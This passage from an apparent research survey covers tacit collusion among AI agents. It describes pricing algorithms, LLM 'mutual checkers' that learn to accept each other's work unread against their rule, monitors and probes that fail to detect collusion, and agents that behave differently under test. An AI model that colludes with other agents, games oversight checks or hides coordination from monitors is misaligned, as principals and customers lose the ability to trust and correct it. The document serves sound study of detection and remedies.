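The number of critics matters most if they fail independently. If each has a 30% chance of flagging a false answer, the chance that ten independent critics all miss it or keep quiet is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If all ten are copies that respond identically, the chance is still 70%.

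The mutual checkers don't refute Drexler, because they worked under most of the conditions on the left. There were only two, usually based on the same model, and they exchanged messages and remembered earlier episodes. They accepted nothing unchecked in the first episode, which also fits Drexler's claim about single decisions.

Using different models may not be enough, however. Cahyono paired agents that had no memory of earlier episodes and counted the runs in which both accepted unchecked work at least twice within about five episodes. This happened in 21 of 45 runs (47%) with two copies of the same model and 38 of 90 runs (42%) with two different models. But both agents earned points for accepting correct work, so they shared an objective, whereas Drexler's proposal calls for opposed objectives as well as different models.

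Critics object that if several very capable systems would all gain by cooperating, they will probably find a way to do it. They might not need to communicate if each could predict what the others would do. Drexler replies that his argument requires only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so examples of arrangements that would fail don't refute it. That is a fair reply to the claim that collusion is inevitable, but developers would still have to know which arrangements work, and collusion might look like honest agreement.

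Critics also doubt that developers can make the systems' interests truly opposed. A debate with one winner and one loser is zero-sum, so the debaters can't both gain from a truce within it. But if both also want to avoid being shut down, they may gain by cooperating against the people who run the debate. Drexler wants to avoid this by using systems that perform limited tasks. The disagreement depends largely on whether training would give such systems long-term goals beyond their tasks.

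### Where competition law draws the line

Sellers have no shared principal that can redesign their rewards, so customers have to rely on the law. American law focuses on explicit agreements, partly because they are easier to prohibit. A court can order two shops to stop discussing prices, but it can't easily order a shop to ignore how its rival will respond to a price cut, because any sensible owner considers this. The court would have to decide what price the shop should charge instead.

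High prices are ambiguous evidence of restraint, since they may instead reflect higher costs or strong demand. Tacit restraint therefore mostly falls outside the law, even though it costs customers as much as a cartel that charges the same prices.

Sharing software comes closer to breaking competition law. Jain and Kiran describe a statement filed in a hotel price-fixing case in March 2024, in which the US Federal Trade Commission and Department of Justice warned that hotels can't use algorithms to evade competition law. The Department of Justice also accused RealPage, which makes rent-setting software, of enabling landlords to share sensitive data and align their rents.

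Several changes in 2025 and 2026 also concern shared software:

- **Hotels.** In August 2025, a federal appeals court ruled in *Gibson v. Cendyn* that Las Vegas hotels hadn't restrained trade merely by each licensing the same pricing software. The appeal did not involve a claim that the hotels had agreed with each other.
- **RealPage.** In November 2025, the Department of Justice proposed a settlement limiting how the company uses landlords' private data. For example, private data that it uses to train its models would have to be at least a year old.
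- **New York.** A law that took effect in December 2025 restricts landlords' use of software that combines rental data from several owners and recommends rents.
- **California.** Since January 2026, state law has banned the use of a common pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade. It also bans coercing others to adopt the algorithm's recommended price. Plaintiffs can now start a case without first presenting facts that tend to rule out independent action.

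None of these changes makes high prices alone illegal. Two sellers that train separate programs on their own sales and never agree on anything still seem to be outside the ban on agreements. If they bought the same program, it might meet California's definition of a common pricing algorithm, but a violation would still require an agreement or coercion.

Jain and Kiran propose that firms disclose the prompts they give their pricing agents and test different wordings in simulated markets before using them. They also want regulators to explain when similar prompts could create legal liability. These measures might discourage prompts that lead to restraint, but a prompt as ordinary as "maximise profit" can also lead to it. A law against the restraint itself would cover such cases, but a court would need a reliable estimate of what prices would have been under competition.

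## How far restraint can be detected

An observer who suspects that two rivals are holding back may want to show that they pass up moves that would benefit them in the short run, that each one's restraint depends on the other's, or that an agent aims at restraint. Each of these requires more access than the one before.

| What the observer wants to establish | What the observer needs |
|---|---|
| The rivals act less aggressively than they profitably could | Records of moves and payoffs, and a benchmark |
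| They sustain the pattern jointly | The ability to experiment on the agents |
| An agent aims at it | The agent's written reasoning or internal computations |

Not every purpose requires evidence of outcomes, of what sustains them, and of the agents' aims. Accidental restraint harms customers as much as deliberate restraint, so a regulator who only wants lower prices may need to look only at outcomes. Choosing a remedy is harder without knowing what sustains the restraint, and a court that assigns blame may also consider the agents' aims.

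### The same price under different costs

The Q-learners that Calvano and colleagues studied typically charged about 1.78. The researchers knew this was high because they had set the unit cost at 1. Outside a simulation, an observer usually has to estimate the cost. The table applies the study's demand formula to the same price under three assumed costs.

| Assumed unit cost | One-shot equilibrium price | Monopoly price | Position of 1.78 between the two |
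|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.47 | 1.93 | 68% of the way |
| 1.20 | 1.65 | 1.98 | 39% of the way |
| 1.35 | 1.78 | 2.03 | 0% |

Two sellers with a cost of 1.35 would charge 1.78 without mutual restraint. Nobody could tell them by price alone from sellers with a cost of 1 that had raised their price two thirds of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. An outcome screen, a test for suspicious patterns in prices or profits, therefore needs a benchmark of competitive behaviour.

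A comparison can sometimes replace calculating the competitive price. The study of German petrol stations, for example, compared changes in margins between stations with and without nearby rivals. This method works only where such a comparison is available, and it shows a change in competition across many stations, not that a particular station held back.

### Calibrated regret

In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) proposed auditing one seller at a time. The regulator checks whether the seller did about as well as it could have against the prices its rivals actually charged, rather than estimating a competitive price for the whole market. By their definition, a seller that passes this test is not colluding, whatever the other sellers were doing.

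They measure the shortfall as calibrated regret. Let pₜ be the seller's price in round t, c its unit cost and xₜ(p) the quantity it would have sold in that round at price p. Its profit at price p is uₜ(p) = (p − c) × xₜ(p). A remapping σ replaces each price the seller used with another, such as "0.52 whenever you charged 0.60". Over T rounds,

calibrated regret = max over σ of (1/T) × Σₜ [uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ)].

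This is the most the seller could have gained per round by consistently replacing its prices.

In the example that Hartline and colleagues use, the sellers' costs are 0.10 and 0.20. Each buyer values each product at a random amount between 0 and 1, and buys whichever offers the better deal, or neither if both cost more than they are worth to the buyer. The one-shot equilibrium prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. Suppose the sellers instead charge 0.60 and 0.66, which raises both their profits. The rest of the arithmetic follows from the demand in the example:

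| | Price charged | Profit per buyer | Best price against the rival | Profit at that price | Calibrated regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller 1 | 0.60 | 0.171 | 0.52 | 0.177 | 0.006 |
| Seller 2 | 0.66 | 0.120 | 0.56 | 0.130 | 0.009 |

At the one-shot equilibrium, both would have a regret of 0.

The remapping matters because a seller may know something about demand. Suppose seller 2 always charges 0.66, and seller 1 can recognise the quarter of buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less. Seller 1 charges these buyers 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, earning an average of 0.178 per buyer. The best single price, 0.52, would earn 0.177. Seller 1 therefore has no best-in-hindsight regret, a weaker measure that compares a seller only with fixed prices. But if it kept the 0.30 and replaced 0.66 with 0.52, it would earn 0.197. Its calibrated regret is therefore 0.019, so the audit can detect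 its restraint towards seller 2.

### What passes and what fails

To run the audit, the regulator needs the seller to report, for every round, the probability it gave to each price, the price it drew, and the quantity it sold. The regulator uses these logs to estimate what other prices would have earned. If the seller charges 0.52 in only 5% of rounds, each sale at 0.52 counts 20 times, to make up for the rounds in which it charged something else. The method works only if the seller tries every price now and then. Hartline and colleagues prove that a wide range of good pricing algorithms can do so at little cost by occasionally choosing a price at random.

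The regulator then adds a margin of error to the estimated regret, and the seller passes if the total is at most twice a chosen target. Since the regulator may not know the seller's true cost, it uses the cost within a permitted range that gives the lowest estimated regret.

Several kinds of seller from the earlier experiments would get different results:

- **Q-learners at 1.78 fail if the regulator knows their cost.** A one-period price cut would add about 0.03 to a profit of 0.32. The rival's later retaliation doesn't count, because the calculation holds the rival's prices fixed. The seller therefore fails whether threats, coupling or untried deviations keep its price high.
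- **A no-regret learner can pass while its opponent fails.** In the example of high prices without threats, the learner's 0.95 is its best price against an opponent that charges 1 or 0.45 at random. The opponent could have won every sale by charging 0.90, so its regret is 0.675 per round.
- **A seller that prices badly fails.** A program that drifts above the monopoly price has high regret even if it shows no mutual restraint. Hartline and colleagues consider this acceptable because good algorithms are available.
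- **A seller that acts as though its costs were higher may pass.** So may one that ignores information that would have led it to charge less.

Failing the audit is therefore evidence that the seller passed up a profitable deviation, but not of why. If all sellers' calibrated regret approaches zero, however, restraint sustained by future punishment can't persist, because each price must be close to a best response in the round when the seller charges it.

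The main practical difficulty is the amount of data needed. If a seller chooses among 15 prices between 0 and 1 and gives each at least a 1% chance in every round, the formula in the paper requires about 420 billion rounds for 95% confidence and a margin of error of 0.01. This is a worst-case guarantee, and a real audit might need far fewer rounds, but even a thousandth of that would be too many for most shops.

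### Missing data and unknown costs

Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, removed the requirement that a seller try every price. A shop may harmlessly avoid some prices, for example by always charging 2.99 instead of 3.00. Under their method, the regulator fills gaps in the data with the outcomes least favourable to the seller that still fit the logged data. Hartline et al. call the result pessimistic regret.

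For example, suppose seller 1 can charge only 0.45, 0.52 or 0.60 and has never tried 0.52. It sells to 49% of buyers at 0.45 and to 34% at 0.60. Sales can't rise with the price, so at 0.52 it would sell to between 34% and 49%. The regulator assumes 49%, so it estimates the seller's regret for charging 0.60 at about 0.036, when the true figure is 0.006. Trying 0.52 a few times would correct this estimate, so a competitive seller has a reason to do it.

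The refinement also strengthens the case for using calibrated regret rather than best-in-hindsight regret, the weaker measure. Hartline and colleagues construct a market in which neither seller has special knowledge of demand, but one manipulates the other into charging high prices in a substantial share of rounds. Both earn more than they would by competing, and both pass a test based on best-in-hindsight regret.

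Sellers' unknown costs remain the largest gap in detection. One audit examined Q-learning sellers that had settled on high prices. Their estimated regret was high when the audit used a narrow, accurate cost range, but low when the range extended far beyond their actual cost, even though the sellers had used their true costs in training and weren't trying to deceive anyone.

In the two-seller example, a price of 0.60 is the most profitable response to a rival's 0.66 for a seller with a cost of about 0.26, and a price of 0.66 is the most profitable response to a rival's 0.60 for a seller with a cost of about 0.38. The sellers' true costs are only 0.10 and 0.20, but both sellers pass if the regulator allows any cost up to 0.40.

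The researchers see the audit as a possible *per se* rule, meaning a ban that applies without inquiry into a practice's effects. Narrowing the cost range would require examining the particular market more closely, an approach American courts call the rule of reason. Platforms that supply pricing software could help by logging the costs sellers enter.

The audit also covers only what the seller actually did. A seller that tosses a coin to choose between a collusive program and a competitive one passes if it ends up running the competitive one. Someone has to experiment on an agent to learn what it would have done in other circumstances.

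### Experiments on the agents

Market data record how one particular group of programs behaves while it is together, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso point out, and this can't show what holds the pattern in place. Combined with tests on agents that are still learning, their tests on frozen policies can help to separate the explanations of high prices:

| Explanation | Experiment | Result that supports it |
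|---|---|---|
| Learned threats | Force a price cut, then search for the most profitable plan of deviation against the frozen rival | Neither pays |
| Untried deviations | Search for the same plan, and check how often the agent tried those moves in training | A plan pays, but the agent rarely tried it |
| Coupling | Leave learning on, and have each program also update its estimates for prices it didn't charge | Restraint disappears |
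| A habit specific to one pair | Pair each agent with one from another training run | Restraint disappears |
| A mechanical return to rest | Force a price rise as well as a cut | The response is the same |

None of these results is conclusive by itself. For example, updating the estimates for other prices also reveals untried deviations, so it can end restraint that had nothing to do with coupling. Forcing price cuts while both programs are still learning could help distinguish the two explanations. If prices recover from a forced price war, coupling is the more likely explanation. If a few forced cuts end the restraint for good, the programs had probably never discovered that undercutting is profitable. Freezing the programs would hide this difference, because coupling exists only while they learn.

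Testing an agent against scripted opponents shows whether its restraint depends on who it faces. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched each trained Q-learner with nine such opponents. On the audit's price index, the Q-learners had averaged 0.67 with their training partners but only 0.155 against the scripts. Even against an opponent that always charged the monopoly price, they averaged only 0.22. A regulator who tested them one at a time against standard opponents would have found little cause for concern.

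Finding the best deviation was easy with these Q-learners because a frozen rival presents only 225 situations. An agent built on a neural network or a language model presents far too many for an exact calculation. An experimenter could instead train a second agent to exploit a frozen copy of the first. If the second agent found no profitable deviation, one might still exist, because a better search could succeed.

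Access is the larger obstacle. An owner can copy its own agent and test it against scripted opponents, but it can't freeze the rival's agent. It could force its own agent to cut prices in the real market, but that might start a price war, and the rival's agent would keep learning during the test. A regulator would need a realistic simulation of demand and the legal power to obtain both agents, including whatever they have stored about past rounds.

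Agents may also behave differently under test. Hartline and colleagues point to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars passed emissions tests they would have failed on the road. They also cite the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's warning that testing can reveal bugs but never prove there are none. A simulation covers only some of the inputs an agent will meet, and collusion may occur on the others.

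### Reading what agents write

Language-model agents seem easier to inspect, because they explain their reasoning before they set a price. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) examined whether those explanations match behaviour. The study covered nine models, all released in 2025 or earlier, in markets with two sellers, and eight of them in markets with three. Every seller in a market used the same model. Each model had six to ten runs of 300 rounds in each type of market.

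The researchers measured two kinds of faithfulness. Structural faithfulness is how accurately the written reasoning describes which quantities influence which others. In the two-seller markets, they used another language model to extract causal claims from the reasoning, such as "my rival's price affects my profit", and statistical tests to find which quantities actually helped to predict which others. The score runs from 0 to 1, and a high score means that the two sets of links agree.

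Intent faithfulness concerns whether an agent competes or cooperates as much as it claims to. Lee and Park classified the language of each round and each price as competitive, cooperative or neutral, then compared the overall frequencies for language with those for prices. A divergence of 0 means the frequencies match, and 1 is the maximum.

| Model | Δ, two sellers | Δ, three sellers | Structural faithfulness, two sellers | Intent divergence, two sellers |
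|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 36% | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 27% | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 19% | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 18% | 10% | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −30% | −55% | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | −82% | −68% | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 9B | −89% | not tested | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | −113% | −59% | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −220% | −157% | 0.67 | 0.35 |

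The model that held back most, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had one of the lowest scores for structural faithfulness, while GPT-5 had the highest score and also kept profits above the competitive level. In the three-seller markets, Lee and Park compared which rivals each agent mentioned with which sellers' past prices helped to predict another seller's prices. GPT-5 again had the closest match. Across the nine models, they found no significant relationship between structural faithfulness and Δ, but with so few models they could easily have missed a real one.

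A regulator who treated a mismatch between words and actions as a warning sign would have suspected the wrong sellers. The models with the highest intent divergence earned less than they would have at the one-shot equilibrium. The two Claude models had the lowest divergence and were cooperative in both language and behaviour, so someone reading their written reasoning could have noticed the restraint.

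GPT-5 presents a different problem because accurate reasoning doesn't rule out restraint. A seller can truthfully say that a rival's price affects its own profit even when it is competing fiercely. A cooperative statement also doesn't prove that the agent acted on it. Fish and colleagues could show that concern about price wars affected prices only because they replaced the agents' notes and saw the prices change.

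The title of the full paper claims that monitoring written reasoning "cannot detect" collusion, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. Lee and Park didn't ask a monitor to pick out the collusive sellers. Their intent measure is also crude. It counts a price as cooperative if it is above the rival's last price, so two sellers that both stay at the monopoly price count as neutral. It also compares overall frequencies, so an agent could write about cooperation in exactly the rounds in which it undercuts and still get a perfect score of 0.

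The table's benchmark profits for two sellers are also wrong. The demand formula gives each seller 0.223 at the one-shot equilibrium and 0.3375 at the monopoly price, but Lee and Park list 0.183 and 0.316. If they calculated Δ from their listed figures, two fully competitive sellers would appear to have a Δ of 30%. This would explain how Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 104% with one of the prompts when the maximum is 100%. With the correct figures, the averages would be about 79% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 30% for GPT-5 and 8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and Mistral 7B would fall below zero. The benchmarks for three sellers are nearly right.

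### Signals inside the model

Researchers have also tried to detect collusion from the numbers a language model computes internally as it writes. They train a probe, a small classifier that learns which patterns in these numbers are associated with collusion. A common measure of how well a probe works is the AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen colluder higher than a randomly chosen honest agent. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

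Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, put a probe on every agent and combined the results into a score for the group. They trained the probes on simulated committees in which some members had secret instructions to collude, and tested them on blackjack games in which colluders passed information through innocent-looking public signals. The best combination method reached 0.99 or higher on each of four models. A Claude Sonnet model that read the transcripts caught only 11 of 20 colluding games, even with examples from the probes' training data.

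The probes performed worse when collusion had emerged without an instruction to collude, which is closer to tacit restraint. Reading transcripts is not an easy alternative in such cases. In one such setting, agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes.

Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, found a likely reason for the gap. In the earlier tests, every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. They added agents that received the same instruction but refused it. A probe trained using Rose and colleagues' method scored 0.46 at separating colluders from refusers, no better than guessing. A probe trained with refusers among its examples scored 1.00, but this fell to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instruction from the text the model read.

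The researchers then gave agents the same instruction and let each decide whether to follow it. A probe trained on these choices still scored 0.73 with the instruction removed, so the model's internal state contains some trace of the decision. However, the probe is a weak alarm. At its best, it caught 45% of collusion attempts while raising false alarms in 1% of honest groups. If one group in a hundred colludes, 10,000 groups would produce about 45 correct alarms and 99 false ones.

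Mohsin and Rahman also fine-tuned some agents to pursue the collusive goal without any instruction. The probe trained with refusers separated these agents from similar honest ones with a score of 0.995, but at the alarm threshold from the earlier tests, it also flagged 21% to 28% of the honest groups. The researchers caution that the probe may have responded to some trace of the fine-tuning instead of the goal.

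The same probe scored 0.50 on records of the mutual checkers, the agents that learned to accept each other's work unread. A classifier that counted words scored 0.89, because those agents openly discussed what they were doing. Two language models that learn to hold back without instructions or messages would leave neither kind of evidence. It is not known whether a probe could detect them.

Probes also need access to the internals of every agent in the group, which competing firms are unlikely to grant. Even if they did, the table in a table-based Q-learner could show that the program assigns a low value to undercutting, but nothing in the table corresponds to an aim of holding back.

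### Quiet between adversaries

An observer of two adversaries lacks even the approximate benchmark that costs and demand provide for prices. In the attack game, a lone attack that takes 4 and uses up 1 gains 3, so a side that doesn't attack gives up that gain. If the same attack would take only 0.5, it would lose 0.5, and not attacking is the best one-shot action. To tell these cases apart, the observer has to estimate what an attack that never happened would have achieved.

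The regret audit can't supply that estimate safely. A seller can try every price now and then, but an army can't launch occasional random attacks to show an auditor that attacking wouldn't benefit it. Pessimistic regret would fail nearly every peaceful side, since it assigns each untried attack the best result that the data don't rule out. For agents that fight with software, developers could collect the data in a simulation, if the simulation represents the opponent's defences well enough.

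Counting attacks is not a substitute. The guns in the trenches kept firing during truces, so a count of shells would have missed the restraint. The opposite mistake is to see restraint in any quiet period, which could have at least four explanations:

- **Restraint.** Each side could gain by attacking now, but holds back as long as the other does.
- **Deterrence.** An attack would cost a side more than it gained straight away, because the target is well defended or would hit back at once.
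- **Incapacity.** A side has no working means of attack.
- **Hidden preparation.** A side expects to gain more by attacking later.

Deterrence has a narrower meaning here than usual. It excludes the threat of retaliation in later rounds, because that threat often sustains mutual restraint.

A side that is preparing to attack can look as if it is keeping a truce for a long time. Suppose it could gain 3 by attacking now, or 11 by attacking once it has found a better method. With δ at 0.95, and ignoring what happens after the attack, the side gains more by waiting if the wait is at most 25 rounds.

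Each pair of explanations predicts something different that an observer could look for:

| Pair | Observation that would separate them |
|---|---|
| Restraint or deterrence | The opponent's defences lapse briefly, but it can still retaliate later. A restrained side stays quiet, while a deterred side attacks. |
| Restraint or incapacity | The opponent breaks the truce. A restrained side can hit back, while an incapable one can't. |
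| Restraint or preparation | The side gains secret access to the opponent's systems, or positions forces that are useful mainly for a first strike. This points to preparation. |
| Deterrence or incapacity | A weakly defended third party offers a similar prize. A deterred side may attack it, while an incapable one can't. |
| Deterrence or preparation | The opponent strengthens its defences. A deterred side loses interest, while a preparing side looks for a way round them. |
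| Incapacity or preparation | An inspection finds working weapons or attack tools that the side has not used. This rules out incapacity. |

These observations can mislead. A restrained side may keep weapons ready so that its threat to retaliate is credible, and a preparing side may ignore a lapse in the defences to avoid revealing itself. The explanations can also overlap, since a side that cannot yet attack may be building the means to do so.

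Some tests of restraint are dangerous, because lowering one's defences to see what the other side does may invite an attack. On a computer network, a defender can more safely use a decoy, a system that looks valuable and poorly protected but contains nothing important. An attack on it would be evidence against restraint, but the absence of one would prove little, because a careful opponent might recognise the decoy.

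Opposed principals, like competing firms, can each copy and test their own agent but not their opponent's. A state might therefore learn that its own agent holds back only when its opponent's does, without learning why the opponent's agent holds back.

A principal that runs both agents can detect restraint much more easily because it can create its own benchmark. For example, a company that wants to know whether its attacking program is going easy on its defending program can plant 20 known weaknesses in the defender's system and count how many the attacker exposes. If the attacker exposes 4 against its usual partner but 15 against an unfamiliar defender with the same weaknesses, a lack of ability can't explain the difference. The company could then freeze both programs and search for attacks that would have increased the attacker's reward. It can test checkers similarly by slipping work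 with known faults into what they review.

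## What ends restraint and what preserves it

Restraint usually requires a stable partner, memory of past rounds, moves visible to both sides, and a shared gain. Removing any of these can end it. How reliably that happens depends on the kind of agent and what it has learned.

### A new partner

Frozen Q-learners mostly lose their restraint when paired with a partner from another training run. Eschenbaum and colleagues found that two pairs could settle on the same high price but punish the same price cut differently, so each program's responses suit only its old partner. When the new rival also had different costs, Δ fell by 72% on average. Programs that keep learning can recover, but Lopes de Moraes and De Losso point out that this takes tens of thousands of periods at real prices, which costs their owners money.

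Cahyono tested new partners with the language models that accept each other's work without the full log the rule requires, which is too long to send. The tests give detailed evidence of how a shared habit ends, though this habit isn't mutual restraint in the strict sense.

Cahyono saved each pair's history once both agents had accepted unread work in two episodes, collecting 15 histories for each of three models. Cahyono then ran several continuations from each history, changing one thing in each. To replace an agent, Cahyono wiped its memory and left its partner's intact.

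When a newcomer replaced one of the agents and the reward had also stopped, the newcomer never accepted unread work, so the pair's collusion ended. The experienced agent kept accepting unread work in most of its verdicts (73% with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 56% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite). Telling the experienced GPT-6-Luna agent about its new partner made no difference.

If the reward continued, the habit usually returned. In Gemini pairs with one experienced agent, both agents accepted at least twice within five episodes in 13 of 15 runs, compared with 4 of 15 when both were new. For GPT-6-Luna, the figures were 15 of 30 and 2 of 15, while DeepSeek pairs always returned to the habit, even when both agents were new. The habit also returned in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer was based on a different model.

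Cahyono explains the contrast with Q-learners by saying that the language models had learned to accept a summary as good enough evidence from any partner. High prices may not carry over to a new partner as easily. In a small pilot, GPT-6-Luna sellers reached collusive prices in three of five markets. Over the next ten periods in each of those three markets, both prices stayed in the collusive range in all 30 periods with the original pair, but in only 9 of 30 when one seller was replaced. The new sellers opened above the monopoly price, so replacing a seller ended the pattern but did not restore competition.

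### Rewards, penalties and memory

The table shows how often both agents accepted unread work after each change. In the last four rows, the reward also stopped without notice.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops with notice | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained penalty of 10 points | 66% | 100% | 98% |
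| Same penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| No private reflections | 66% | 100% | 90% |
| No record of reasons for verdicts | 26% | 99% | 100% |
| No past messages | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| No memory at all | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The notice sometimes changed what agents wrote but not what they did. One DeepSeek agent noted that the reward was over and accepted anyway, and a Gemini agent wrote that it was "torn" but also accepted.

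The penalty should have made accepting unprofitable. If 87% of the work is correct, as in an earlier experiment with this game, accepting now loses 1.3 points on average and rejecting gains 1.3. But the test lasted only four episodes, and the DeepSeek agents accepted in all of them, so they never saw what rejecting would earn.

Partial memory was often enough to preserve collusion, though which part mattered depended on the model. In a further test with five GPT-6-Luna histories, pairs that remembered only their last two episodes stopped colluding as soon as the reward ended. Pairs that remembered five colluded in 24% of the first five episodes after the reward ended and then stopped, while pairs with full memory kept colluding across all ten episodes, at a rate of 72%. For this model, remembering that collusion earned a reward seems to sustain it, but repeating it without reward doesn't.

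These figures may overstate persistence, because Cahyono tested only pairs that had formed the habit within ten episodes. Persistence also depends on the task. When GPT-6-Luna agents searched databases instead of checking code, telling them that the reward had ended reduced mutual acceptance to 1 episode in 25.

Once the channel was repaired, the agents immediately began rejecting nearly all faulty work. Cahyono told them that complete logs could now get through, then planted faults in one agent's work for three episodes. Among agents with the old habit, GPT-6-Luna and DeepSeek each accepted none of 45 faulty pieces, and Gemini accepted 2 of 45. Agents with wiped memories accepted none. The repair works because an agent that can read the log can both follow the rule and give the correct verdict, so the rule no longer conflicts with the reward. Sellers that keep prices high have no equivalent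 fault to repair, because the high prices themselves earn them more.

### Hidden moves

Restraint between language-model sellers weakened when one couldn't see its rival's prices. In a typical run by Keppo and colleagues, the seller with full data first tried a price of 1.65. Its rival stayed at 1.60, so it settled just below that, at 1.55.

*Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) studied learning programs that set prices and bid for advertising. Giving them more information about bids barely changed profits and made collusion only slightly stronger. The study suggests that platforms may do better to change sellers' incentives than to change what sellers can see.

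### Bans, fines and a third seller

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, compared a written ban with enforced rules. Two firms run by language models each chose how much of two products to make. The written ban was an instruction in their prompts not to collude or divide the market. Under the enforced rules, a simple program checked public output figures for signs of coordination, such as each firm taking over one product. It could issue a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and finally a suspension. Firms could also regain good standing.

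| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe market division | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Fines deter collusion if the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size is at least the extra profit from colluding. The Q-learners charging 1.78 earn about 0.32 per period, compared with 0.223 without restraint, so about 30% of their profit comes from restraint. A fine of 35% of their profit would deter them only if they paid it in at least 87% of periods, and a fine of 75% only if they paid it in at least 40%.

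The enforced rules clearly changed how the firms divided the market, but it is less clear that customers benefited. The collusion score measures specialisation and concentration, two of the signs the enforcement program penalised, so firms may have learned to avoid those signs specifically. The study doesn't report prices, and fines account for part of the fall in profit.

The written ban hardly changed what the firms produced. With two GPT-5 Mini firms, the average collusion score rose from 2.9 to 3.6. Yet a plain instruction not to collude brought prices close to cost in most of the GPT-5 Mini pairings that Keppo and colleagues tested. The wording or the type of market may explain the difference, so a ban that works in one test may not work elsewhere.

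Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, directly measured the prices that DeepSeek-V3.1 agents set in the market that Calvano and colleagues designed. The agents were given the profit and sales prompts from the GPT-4 experiments.

| Measure | Price with profit prompt | Price with sales prompt | One-shot equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.40 | 1.47 |
| Warning that someone monitors the market | 1.58 | 1.45 | 1.47 |
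| Hidden penalty | 1.51 | 1.43 | 1.47 |
| Third seller with random prices | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.38 |

All three measures lowered prices under the profit prompt, where prices had been high. The hidden penalty reduced the profit reported to each agent, with larger reductions for greater or longer overcharging. Garra found no clear sign in the agents' plans that they had noticed the penalty, so it seems to have changed prices without changing what the agents wrote.

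A hidden penalty worked on the sellers but not on the checkers, probably because the sellers had 300 periods to respond and could see how small price changes affected their profit. Adding a third seller had the largest effect, but some of that was ordinary competition, since a third seller lowers the equilibrium price from 1.47 to 1.38. These results are tentative because each combination had only seven runs.

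### Platform rules that reward price cuts

An online marketplace can also decide which sellers its customers see. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2020), in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, studied a rule that shows customers only the cheapest sellers. Undercutting then wins more customers, but two sellers competing for a single displayed spot can still sustain monopoly pricing if the discount factor δ exceeds 0.5.

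Among Q-learners with δ at 0.95, this rule lowered prices by 7% but left customers about 7% worse off, because they lost the choice between two different products. When the products were more alike, prices fell by 8% and customers were 35% better off, so a lower price alone does not show that a rule helped.

The stronger rule also rewards past price cuts. The cheapest seller becomes the only one on display and keeps its place unless it raises its price or a rival undercuts it by more than a set margin. This makes it harder for rivals to retaliate against a seller that cuts its price.

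Suppose two sellers with a cost of 1 take turns on display at the monopoly price of 1.80. Each earns an average of about 0.276 per period under the study's demand formula. If one cuts its price slightly, it wins the display and earns about 0.55 in that period. If the margin by which a rival must undercut it is 1.30, it can then charge 1.30 and keep the display forever, because a rival would need a negative price to displace it. It earns about 0.28 per period from then on, so the cut is profitable however patient the sellers are.

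In the simulations, this rule lowered prices much further and sometimes left customers more than 75% better off. Johnson and colleagues explain in their 2023 published version that such rules stop the programs from taking turns to serve the market and splitting the profit. But a margin that protects a price-cutter can also protect it from a cheaper newcomer. Johnson and colleagues raise this problem for a simpler rule under which the first winner keeps its place unless it raises its price.

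### One mistaken attack

Where restraint is useful, it has to survive accidental attacks. If two agents play tit-for-tat in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and one attacks once by mistake, they then take turns attacking indefinitely. Each averages 2.5 per round instead of the 3 it would get from mutual restraint.

Rival agents can end a cycle of retaliation by sometimes forgiving an attack. If the victim of each attack forgives it with a probability of one in four, the first mistaken attack leads to three more on average.

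Forgiveness also makes deliberate attacks more tempting. An agent that attacks once and then holds back gains 2 immediately and loses 3 in the next round if its rival retaliates. With δ at 0.95 and a one-in-four chance of forgiveness, the expected loss is 0.75 × 0.95 × 3 ≈ 2.14, just enough to deter the attack.

| Response to an attack | Joint loss after one mistake | Deters a deliberate attack at δ = 0.95? |
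|---|---|---|
| Fight forever | 4 per round, after the first round | Yes |
| Always retaliate once (tit-for-tat) | 1 per round | Yes |
| Forgive one attack in four | About 4 in total | Yes, narrowly |
| Forgive one attack in two | About 2 in total | No |

The feud would end even sooner if A accepted B's first retaliation without hitting back. The joint loss would then be 2, and deterrence would not weaken, but A has to know that the original attack was its own mistake. Neither approach helps if someone else keeps ordering attacks, as headquarters did with the trench raids.

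### Agents that learn to trust

Some learning rules are built to produce reciprocity. LOLA learners often arrive at tit-for-tat, which would leave them open to the same endless feud. Chen, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *In Trust We Survive*, proposed Emergent Trust Learning, which gives an agent a trust score between −1 and 1 and updates it after each round:

new trust = old trust + a × support − b × harm + c × (long-run trust − old trust)

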